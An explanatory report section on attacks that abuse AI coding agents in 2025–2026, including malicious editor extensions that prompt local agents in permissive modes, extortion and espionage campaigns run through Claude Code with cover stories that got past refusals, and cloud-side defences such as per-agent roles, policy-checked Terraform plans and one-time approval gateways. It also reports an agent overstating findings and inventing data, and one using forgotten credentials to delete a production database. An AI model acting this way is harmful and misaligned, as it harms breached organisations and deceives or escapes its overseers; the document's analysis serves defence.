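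At least one attack in 2026 used the same method as the Nx attack, this time through the VS Code extension for Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner. Heal Security's *Threat Actors Exploit OpenVSX Aqua Trivy with Malicious AI Prompts* reports that attackers uploaded two altered versions on 27 and 28 February to Open VSX, a marketplace for editors based on VS Code. Van der Zee and Burckhardt's *Unauthorized AI Agent Execution Code Published to OpenVSX* found that the added code started local coding agents in highly permissive modes and had them inspect the system. OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, confirms that the code tried several AI tools and was meant to publish the results through a GitHub repository. It is unclear how many machines the altered extension reached or how often the agents complied.

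Three incidents in 2026 resemble these attacks, but the attackers used agents differently or not at all. On 17 February, someone used a stolen npm token to alter the coding agent Cline so that installing it also installed a second agent, OpenClaw. The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) reports that the altered package was downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours but had a low impact, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the package didn't start OpenClaw's background service.

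In May, attackers targeted Nx again through its VS Code extension. The Hacker News' *Compromised Nx Console 18.95.0 Targeted VS Code Developers with Credential Stealer* (2026) traces the attack to a developer's stolen GitHub credentials. Nx says users were exposed for only 11 minutes and a few were compromised. The malicious code stole secrets from Claude Code's configuration, among other places, but the report doesn't mention it giving the agent instructions. The code could also create valid signatures for infected npm packages if it obtained the right tokens, so the next attack might not have the missing signature that exposed the one in 2025.

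On 29 October, a tampered version of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in Cursor's extension marketplace. Cursor's *Security notice* estimates that it affected at most 5,000 users. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), the extension tried to give the attacker remote access to the machine and reported the names of environment variables that looked like credentials, but not their values. Although the attackers had altered a coding agent's extension, they used an ordinary backdoor and not the agent itself.

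## Extortion and espionage campaigns run through Claude Code

The attackers behind the Amazon Q and Nx incidents tried to use coding agents that their victims had installed. An attacker can also run an agent on their own machine and direct it at other people's systems. The victim's permission prompts and sandbox then have no effect, because the attacker chooses the agent's settings. The attacker still has to get past the victim's ordinary defences, the model may refuse, and its provider can close the account.

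In 2025, Anthropic disclosed two campaigns of this kind, one for extortion and one for espionage. It calls the attackers GTG-2002 and GTG-1002.

### Extortion of at least 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and then demanded money for not publishing it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude Code worked on every stage:

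- It scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, through which employees connect to internal networks, for weaknesses.
- Inside a network, it looked for important servers and collected credentials.
- It wrote malware and changed it when the first attempts to avoid detection failed.
- It extracted personal, financial and medical records and organised them for sale or blackmail.
- It studied the victims' finances to work out a ransom and wrote a separate note for each victim.

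The criminal supplied a `CLAUDE.md` file with preferred methods, rules for ranking targets and a cover story about authorised security testing. Wiz found that a similar story led to refusals in the Nx attack. In this case the story evidently worked often enough, but Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude refused.

It is less clear which decisions the criminal made. According to the August report, Claude made tactical and strategic decisions, such as how to enter a network and which data to take. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Three months later, Anthropic compared this campaign with the second one and wrote that humans had still been directing the operations. Both descriptions could be true if the criminal set broad goals and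 the agent chose the steps. A session summary that Anthropic simulated for the report fits this reading: the user supplies access to a company, asks for confidential records and wants to move on to the next victim when the work is done.

The criminal threatened to expose the stolen data instead of encrypting the victims' files, as ransomware does. The notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, though the same report says elsewhere that demands occasionally exceeded $500,000. The report doesn't say whether anyone paid. Anthropic banned the accounts, began developing a classifier for this type of activity and shared technical indicators with partners.

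### Espionage against about 30 targets

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Some coverage blurred the difference between targets and breaches. For example, CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* begins by saying that Anthropic had claimed at least 30 breaches.

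The group built a framework that divided each attack into small tasks and assigned them to instances of Claude Code. After an operator entered a target, the agents mapped its systems, looked for vulnerabilities, tested stolen credentials and sorted the data they found by intelligence value. The operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences.

Anthropic estimates that the agent carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It bases this on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. The report also gives times for two example sequences, which allow a rough comparison:

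| Example | Claude's time | Operator's time | Operator's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a vulnerability | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | about 1–14% |
| Extracting and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | about 1–14% |

Neither the estimate nor these times seem to include building the framework. Klein told CyberScoop that people had built it and that this was the hardest part. Anthropic's shorter announcement applies the 80 to 90 percent figure to the whole campaign, which is more than the evidence supports.

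According to the announcement, humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. The operators approved the step from reconnaissance to active exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to move further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. If "campaign" means the attack on one target, as it seems to in the full report, 30 targets would have required 120 to 180 decisions if all had reached the last stage. Most didn't, so the real number was probably much lower. In effect, the attackers reserved human approval for the most serious actions, as AWS advises its customers to do.

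The group also needed people because the agent's reports were unreliable. Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The agent tested credentials itself, which easily exposes false ones, but judging whether a stolen document is valuable takes someone who knows the subject. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks but doesn't say how many there were or how much time the group lost to them.

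Anthropic says the sustained nature of the activity eventually triggered detection, but doesn't describe the signal in more detail. Each task looked legitimate on its own, so the operation would have been hard to spot from single requests, just as the problem in the customer-data example is hard to spot from `git push` alone. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. The response came too late to prevent the confirmed intrusions, and Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access on to other teams.

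### Labour, speed and unfamiliar systems

Klein estimated that the espionage work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. That is Anthropic's judgement rather than a measurement, but the division of labour makes a large saving in staff plausible. Once the group had built the framework, each additional target required mainly computing time and a few reviews, so the group could attempt intrusions that would not have been worth a week of a specialist's time.

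The gain in speed is harder to judge. At its peak, the agent made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported thousands per second and corrected the figure the next day. A high request rate isn't proof of fast progress, because ordinary network scanners also work faster than people. An agent saves time mainly between commands, when a person would have to read the output and decide what to do next. According to the usage logs, the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, so the campaign seems to have kept to its operators' working hours.

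The most important change may be that an agent can work its way through unfamiliar systems, as in the staging repair. An intruder needs to do the same when a stolen password opens a database they have never seen, and the database contains a login for another system. GTG-1002's agents worked out which credentials gave access to which services without human direction. Anthropic writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its report on later cases, that operators often may not understand a victim's systems and leave the details to the AI.

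This lowers the skill needed for part of the work, but the known operators were not all beginners. GTG-1002 could build a complex framework. In a Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic disrupted in 2026, two operators were undergraduates in a computer and communications department, and one had interned at a security company. Anthropic concludes that AI has closed the gap between state-sponsored groups and individuals, and CyberScoop opened its coverage with that claim. Small groups and individuals did reach many victims in these cases, but it is unclear from the cases how the same people would have done without an agent.

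Attackers can also tolerate errors that would be unacceptable to a company, whose developers need every consequential step to go right. An extortionist can profit from one successful intrusion and abandon the other targets. If each of 30 attempts has an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 percent, and the average number of successes is three.

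None of this requires a new method of attack. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source security testing tools, and its own development work went mainly into connecting them to Claude. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares the group with other users in an analysis of 832 banned Anthropic accounts from March 2025 to March 2026. It classifies their activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several accounts rated low-risk used more than 30. According to the study, the group stood out because of how it had an agent combine the techniques into one operation.

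The study gives GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100. The score adds little to the evidence, because Anthropic designed it and it draws on the same records of the campaign. The rest of the data suggests that such operations were unusual. Although 80 percent of the accounts misused Claude Code, only 6.5 percent used a model to move between systems inside a victim's network, while 69 percent used one to develop tools such as malware. The risk scores of Claude Code users were statistically indistinguishable from those of people who used only the chat interface or the API, so access to a coding agent did not by itself make someone a more serious threat.

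In the 2026 cases, it is harder to tell whether agents provided cheaper labour or new capability. The group with the two undergraduates used agents to search security products for flaws and found several that were previously unknown, which the group confirmed in its own laboratory. Skilled researchers can find such flaws without agents, but a group that couldn't has gained a new capability.

### The dispute over the evidence

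The espionage report drew criticism within days. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can use to search their own systems. He added that the techniques were all available off the shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had to intervene or how reliable the results were.

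The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collects harsher reactions. A security specialist who writes as djnn complained that hardly anything in the report was verifiable, including the tools used and the information taken. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of spreading alarm with dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta competed with Anthropic and had released open models, so both companies had an interest in that argument. Those interests are a reason to check both companies' claims carefully, but they don't show that the claims are false.

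Klein answered some of these points in his interview with CyberScoop. He said Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but didn't want to make them public. He also described the human work in detail and said the operation was neither fully automatic nor fully agentic. He supported the attribution to China by citing overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known groups, the choice of targets and a pause during a Chinese holiday. He said he could not disclose everything.

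Private sharing can help the recipients defend themselves, but it doesn't let the public check the account. Neither the report nor the interview names a victim or a partner that confirmed the findings. Two US House subcommittees held a hearing in December 2025, documented in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* reports that members focused on the campaign. Logan Graham, who works for Anthropic, told them about it.

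Published indicators would have helped other companies confirm the intrusions, but not how much of the work Claude did. The Stack contrasts Anthropic's report with one from the security firm Volexity, which did publish indicators for another group with suspected links to China. Volexity had to infer that this group used a language model from signs such as nonsensical decisions and the pace of its campaigns. Anthropic had better evidence in its records of the model's use, but outsiders can't examine them. Redacted transcripts that included failures would have come closer to answering Easterly.

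Beaumont's point about known techniques is the least damaging to Anthropic's main claim, because Anthropic itself reported that the group used standard tools. But it weakens the description of the operation as "highly sophisticated". It also matters for defenders, since measures that stop these tools should work whether a person or an agent runs them.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model, which the company can monitor, when they had private models of their own. She suggested that they might have wanted to be noticed, as a message to Washington. Nothing published about the campaign confirms this. The group may instead have preferred Claude's results and accepted the risk of losing its accounts.

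### Intrusions into cloud accounts in 2026

Anthropic's report of September 2026 describes operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several reached data or accounts in the cloud:

| Group, as Anthropic describes it | Access or data obtained |
|---|---|
| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters | Full administrative control of one victim's cloud environment, about three hours after starting with a single stolen developer token |
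| Another affiliate in GTG-50014 | Data of roughly 200 customers of a software provider, and over 2,100 sets of Microsoft cloud login tokens from more than 40 corporate tenants |
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Mail from at least eight organisations that used Microsoft 365 |
| GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group with the two undergraduates | Hundreds of megabytes of student data from an education company's cloud storage |

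Collecting the Microsoft tokens took about 34 hours, and Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of the work. The 40 tenants, each one organisation's separate area in the Microsoft cloud, aren't necessarily 40 further breaches, because the attacker may not have used the tokens.

The three-hour takeover shows how quickly one credential can lead to much wider access. One credential also led to wider access at PocketOS, where the agent had no malicious operator. The takeover is weaker evidence of what the agent contributed, because Anthropic doesn't say how long a skilled intruder would have needed with the same token. Easterly's question about which tasks AI accelerated also applies here.

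People kept different amounts of control in these operations. In the Russian campaign, a person made each targeting decision, while scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage without anyone present. Some agents run by ShinyHunters affiliates worked on several victims in parallel for hours or days. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

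This report addresses part of the earlier criticism. It includes indicators such as network addresses and domains for several groups, and it notes that Microsoft published its own account of one of the Russian group's methods in July, so the evidence for that activity doesn't come only from Anthropic. The account of how people and agents divided the work still relies on Anthropic's records. Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable it had found, so they don't show how common such intrusions are. Guru and colleagues found that manipulation of cloud infrastructure was comparatively rare in their sample.

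The 2026 cases also show a weakness in closing accounts as a defence. Attackers stole API keys for AI services from their victims and ran their own agents with them. One ShinyHunters operator used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on such keys. As in the Nx attack, the victim pays for the model, and the activity at first appears to be the victim's own. The provider can revoke the key once it notices the misuse, but this also interrupts the customer's legitimate work, and an attacker with more stolen keys can switch to another.

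## Limits enforced by the cloud system instead of the agent

An attacker who runs a coding agent on their own machine can turn off its prompts and its sandbox, but not the checks in the victim's cloud account. The control plane rejects any request the credential doesn't permit, whether it comes from `kubectl`, `curl` or a Python script. A company can limit its own agents the same way, and the limit applies regardless of how the agent writes a command or which mode the user chose.

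### A separate identity for each agent

If an agent uses a developer's login, the cloud provider can't give the agent different permissions from the developer's. *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two staff members of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to whoever operates it. In AWS, the agent can use a role, a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a limited time. If the agent's session in that role has a name such as `task-118`, AWS's CloudTrail log records the name with each request, so an investigator can tell the agent's requests from the developer's.

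A role's credentials expire after 15 minutes to 12 hours, depending on the settings. Whoever starts the session can also narrow the role's permissions for that session. To diagnose the fault in the staging repair, the agent only needed to read the list of databases and the firewall rules.

Expiry limits how long a forgotten credential remains useful. If the token in PocketOS's file had expired an hour after Crane created it, the agent could not have used it. But expiry doesn't slow down an agent with a valid credential, and PocketOS lost its database to a single request. Expiry also achieves little if the agent can use the developer's login to start another session.

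Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it until it expires. NIST recommends standards such as DPoP, which ties a token to a secret key held by the program that received it. A thief who copies only the token can't use it, although malicious software on the same laptop might be able to use both the token and the key.

### Separate accounts and Kubernetes roles

By default, an identity in one AWS account cannot access resources in another. If staging and production are in different accounts and the agent has a login only for staging, forgetting to switch environments causes an error instead of an outage. The separation is weaker where the accounts share something, such as a deployment system that can change both.

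Inside a Kubernetes cluster, a Role lists the operations allowed in one namespace, and a RoleBinding gives that Role to a user or program. A Role for the staging repair might look like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: agent-repair
  namespace: staging
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "pods/log", "events"]
  verbs: ["get", "list"]
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
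  resources: ["deployments"]
  verbs: ["get", "patch"]
```

With only this Role, the agent can read the pods and logs in `staging` and restart the API. The API server rejects `kubectl delete pods --all`, `kubectl get secret` and requests for pods in any other namespace. Roles can only add permissions, so a forgotten RoleBinding can give the agent more access than this Role grants.

The `patch` permission allows more than restarts. `kubectl rollout restart` works by patching the deployment, and a Role that permits this patch also permits one that reduces the number of running copies to zero. The agent could also patch the deployment to load a secret and print it in the log, which the agent is allowed to read. A team can prevent this by removing `patch` and having a separate program restart the API on request.

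### Protection against deletion

Deletion protection, which Grigorev turned on after losing his database, blocks deletions until someone turns it off. Delayed deletion, which Railway extended to its API, leaves time to cancel a deletion.

AWS Secrets Manager normally keeps a deleted secret for at least seven days, but the option `--force-delete-without-recovery` skips this wait. Deletion protection depends on the agent's other permissions. For example, the AWS operation that resizes a database, `modify-db-instance`, can also turn off the database's deletion protection, so an agent allowed to resize databases may be able to remove the protection.

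Neither measure protects the contents of a database. An agent with the database's password can delete every row while the database itself remains protected.

### One plan and one approval

Suppose a company keeps its orders in an unencrypted production database, and a developer asks an agent to encrypt it. The agent's identity can read production but can't change it. The work could go like this:

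1. The agent adds `storage_encrypted = true` to the Terraform files and saves a plan with `terraform plan -out=change.tfplan`. AWS can't encrypt an existing database in place, so the plan replaces it: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
2. A deployment pipeline, a program that runs a fixed series of steps for every change, checks the plan against a policy and rejects it because it deletes a database.
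3. The agent writes a different change, which takes a snapshot, makes an encrypted copy of it and restores the copy as a second database. The new plan has 3 to add, 0 to change and 0 to destroy, and it passes the policy check.
4. The pipeline stores the plan file and calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A person reads the plan and approves that hash.
5. The pipeline checks the hash again and runs `terraform apply change.tfplan` with its own identity, which the agent can't use.

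The policy can be a few lines long. This version uses `jq` to search the plan:

```shell
terraform show -json change.tfplan | jq -e '
  [.resource_changes[]
   | select(.type == "aws_db_instance")
   | select(.change.actions | index("delete"))]
  | length == 0'
```

The check fails if the plan deletes a database of this type. It also fails if the plan replaces one, because Terraform records a replacement as a deletion and a creation.

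The agent may have run dozens of commands by this point, but none of them needed an approval prompt because the agent's identity couldn't change production. The reviewer makes one decision and can see the three resources that Terraform will create. Fewer requests should also reduce approval fatigue, which NIST warns about too. They won't eliminate it, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The policy should therefore check the plan before a person sees it and reject anything that a rule can recognise as dangerous.

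Terraform refuses to apply a saved plan if the state has changed since someone created the plan. It doesn't refuse because of changes made outside Terraform, such as a colleague removing a firewall rule by hand, so an approval should expire soon.

The policy above doesn't cover Aurora, another AWS database service, which uses the resource type `aws_rds_cluster`. Terraform files can also contain provisioners, which are commands that run during `terraform apply`. A provisioner could call `aws rds delete-db-instance` while the list of planned changes shows only a harmless new resource. AWS will still reject that call if the pipeline's identity has no permission to delete databases.

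HashiCorp says that HCP Terraform, its managed service for this kind of process, checks policies between plan and apply, and that an agent without special permissions can't bypass the mandatory ones. Each run gets temporary cloud credentials that the agent never holds. Each project can have its own cloud account, so an agent limited to one project can't create resources in another's. HashiCorp is describing its own product and gives no measurements. It also acknowledges that the protection is only as strong as the boundaries its customers configure.

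### KedgeFlow: an approval that works once

Applying a saved plan changes the Terraform state, so Terraform normally refuses to apply the same file again. A direct API request often lacks this protection. For example, if an agent asks a payment provider to charge customers and the connection drops before the reply arrives, the agent can't tell whether the charges went through. If it tries again, the provider may charge them twice.

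He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, propose a gateway that ties each approval to one execution. In their design, published in October, the agent has no credential for the system it wants to change:

1. The agent submits a proposed action with its exact target and parameters.
2. A control service checks the proposal against policy and issues a signed permission for that action, with an allowance that works once.
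3. The gateway checks that the agent's request matches the permission and marks the allowance as used in a shared record.
4. The gateway then obtains a credential, checks that the permission is still valid and sends the request.
5. If the reply gets lost, the gateway records the outcome as unknown, and the allowance stays used. A query can establish what happened, but another attempt needs a new approval.

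The shared record changes an allowance from unused to used in one indivisible step. That step can succeed only once, so two gateways can't both use the same approval. If a gateway crashes after this step but before sending the request, the approved change doesn't happen and someone has to approve it again. The guarantee holds only if every route to the target goes through a gateway and nobody restores an old copy of the record. It also covers only the allowance, so the customer can still pay twice if the control service issues two permissions for the same payment.

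To test the shared record, He and Yu had 32 or 128 clients compete for each allowance, with 1, 8 or 32 allowances available. Of the 6,560 attempts, 82 succeeded, one for each allowance. In another test, 32 simultaneous calls with the same permission produced one change and 31 refusals. In a third, the target made the change but returned an error, and the gateway then refused a second call even though it had a new request identifier.

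The tests all ran on one workstation with a simulated target and a script playing the compromised agent. They didn't include a crash of the shared record. The mechanism worked as designed under these conditions, but the tests don't show how it would perform with a real cloud provider.

In one test with a deliberately over-permissive policy, the gateway carried out a harmful action because the action had a valid permission. Valid permissions can also conflict. In an example from the paper, a service needs two of its three machines, and two agents each get approval to take a different machine out of use. Either action would be safe alone, but KedgeFlow doesn't yet coordinate separate approvals, so both could go ahead and leave only one machine running.

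### The Sovereign Assurance Boundary: a certificate before a change

Four months earlier, *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) had proposed requiring a signed certificate for every infrastructure change an agent makes. He and Yu wrote both papers, so neither is independent support for the other.

In this design, software turns the agent's proposal into a structured description of the change, including how to reverse it, and attaches evidence such as measurements and incident tickets. It then calculates a risk score:

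R = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU

B measures how much the change affects, P the extra privileges it needs, D the sensitivity of the data, I how hard it is to reverse, and U how uncertain the evidence is. The Greek letters are weights. The paper doesn't give their values, which a company would set by replaying past incidents.

The checks a change needs depend on the score and the company's policies. Restarting a program that stores no data needs only a policy check. For a firewall change, several automated validators must review it and a person must approve it. An agent may never delete audit logs on its own. If a change passes its checks, the system signs a certificate that is valid for a limited time. Just before the change is made, a broker checks that nobody has revoked the certificate and that the live system still matches the evidence.

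In the staging repair, the sixth command would have gone to a human reviewer because it opened a firewall. The broker's last check would not have caught the problem, because the colleague had removed the rule before the agent started and nothing changed afterwards. The reviewer would have learned the reason for the removal only if the evidence included the security alarm.

He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 proposed changes, which three engineers had labelled with the correct decision. They ran the set five times, for a total of 2,500 attempts:

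| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Unsafe changes admitted | 0.4% |
| Agreement with the engineers on which checks a change needs | 96.8% |
| Fewer human approvals than if a person reviewed every change | 68.2% |
| Median time for a policy check alone | 1.84 milliseconds |
| Median time for a review by three validators | 185 milliseconds |

If the 0.4 percent refers to all attempts, ten unsafe changes were admitted, possibly the same two in each of the five runs. That is too few to estimate a rate for real operations. The prototype ran on one workstation, and the changes to Kubernetes and the cloud providers were simulated. The paper lists seven simpler alternatives, such as fixed access rules or requiring a person to approve everything, but doesn't report error rates for any of them, so it is unclear how much the certificate adds to an ordinary role and a policy check.

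### Setup, outages and leftover logins

These limits take work because someone has to decide what each agent needs, write the roles and policies, and update them when the system changes. To use KedgeFlow, a company must identify every program that can cause each protected effect, according to He and Yu. Grigorev considered even separate AWS accounts too much for one person. Turning on deletion protection and giving the agent a read-only login take much less effort, so a small team could start with those.

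Approval can also prolong an outage. If an agent finds the cause of a failure at 3 am and the person who can approve the repair takes 40 minutes to respond, customers wait 40 minutes longer. The Sovereign Assurance Boundary rejects all high-risk changes if the broker can't get current information about revoked certificates. A network failure can cause this, and an engineer may need to make a high-risk change to restore the network. KedgeFlow can't start new changes while its shared record is unavailable.

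Companies often keep an emergency login for these situations. He and Yu recommend that emergency permissions be narrow, expire quickly and lead to a review. The login also has to be stored where the agent can't read it, or it becomes another way around the limits.

Every other credential on the machine poses the same problem. Creating a read-only role for the agent doesn't remove the administrator's key from `~/.aws/credentials`. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access, as happened at PocketOS. Running the agent in a container or cloud sandbox that holds only the agent's credential avoids this. For Kubernetes, `kubectl auth can-i delete deployments -n production` should print `no` in the agent's session, but the command tests only the login in use.

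Some changes are within the agent's permissions and pass every policy check but are still wrong. After the company creates the encrypted copy of its orders database, the next step is to switch the shop to it. This changes one address and deletes nothing, so the policy allows it. But the copy lacks every order placed since the snapshot. A reviewer who knows this would pause orders before the snapshot is taken and resume them after the switch. The earlier approval of the copy doesn't catch the problem, because creating the copy was harmless.

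### Official guidance in 2026

Several government bodies have published advice on what agents should be allowed to access, but none of it is binding.

The most detailed is ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). ASD's ACSC is Australia's national cyber security centre, and it wrote the guidance with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The two American agencies were the National Security Agency, which announced it on 30 April according to NSA (2026), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose announcement followed a day later (CISA (2026)). Their recommendations include:

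- a distinct identity for each agent, with its own keys
- credentials that expire when the job is complete
- a check of the agent's permissions at every request, not just when it starts
- a person's approval before any action with a high impact
- a rule that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need that approval

The guidance also recommends a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, which resembles Claude Code's auto mode. But it calls for human approval of high-impact actions too, so an automated check alone would not be enough for a change to a production database.

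In its introduction, the guidance goes further and recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Much of the production work in this field would not qualify. The later advice on approving high-impact actions suggests the agencies expect some organisations to use agents for such work anyway.

ASD's ACSC describes these measures as recommendations and says the material is general and isn't legal advice. CISA can issue binding directives to US federal civilian agencies, but this document isn't one. A company could make the recommendations binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract. In a July follow-up, ASD (2026) urged organisations to review the guidance but didn't make it mandatory.

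NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked for comments on a possible project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference listing for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a talk by co-author Galluzzo (2026). According to Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI*, the blog post about shared and long-lived credentials followed on 27 August and drew partly on those responses.

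In mid-November, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still described the project as a potential one and asked for comments. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page now uses in place of "AI". By then, NIST had released a summary of the responses but no finished guide for companies.
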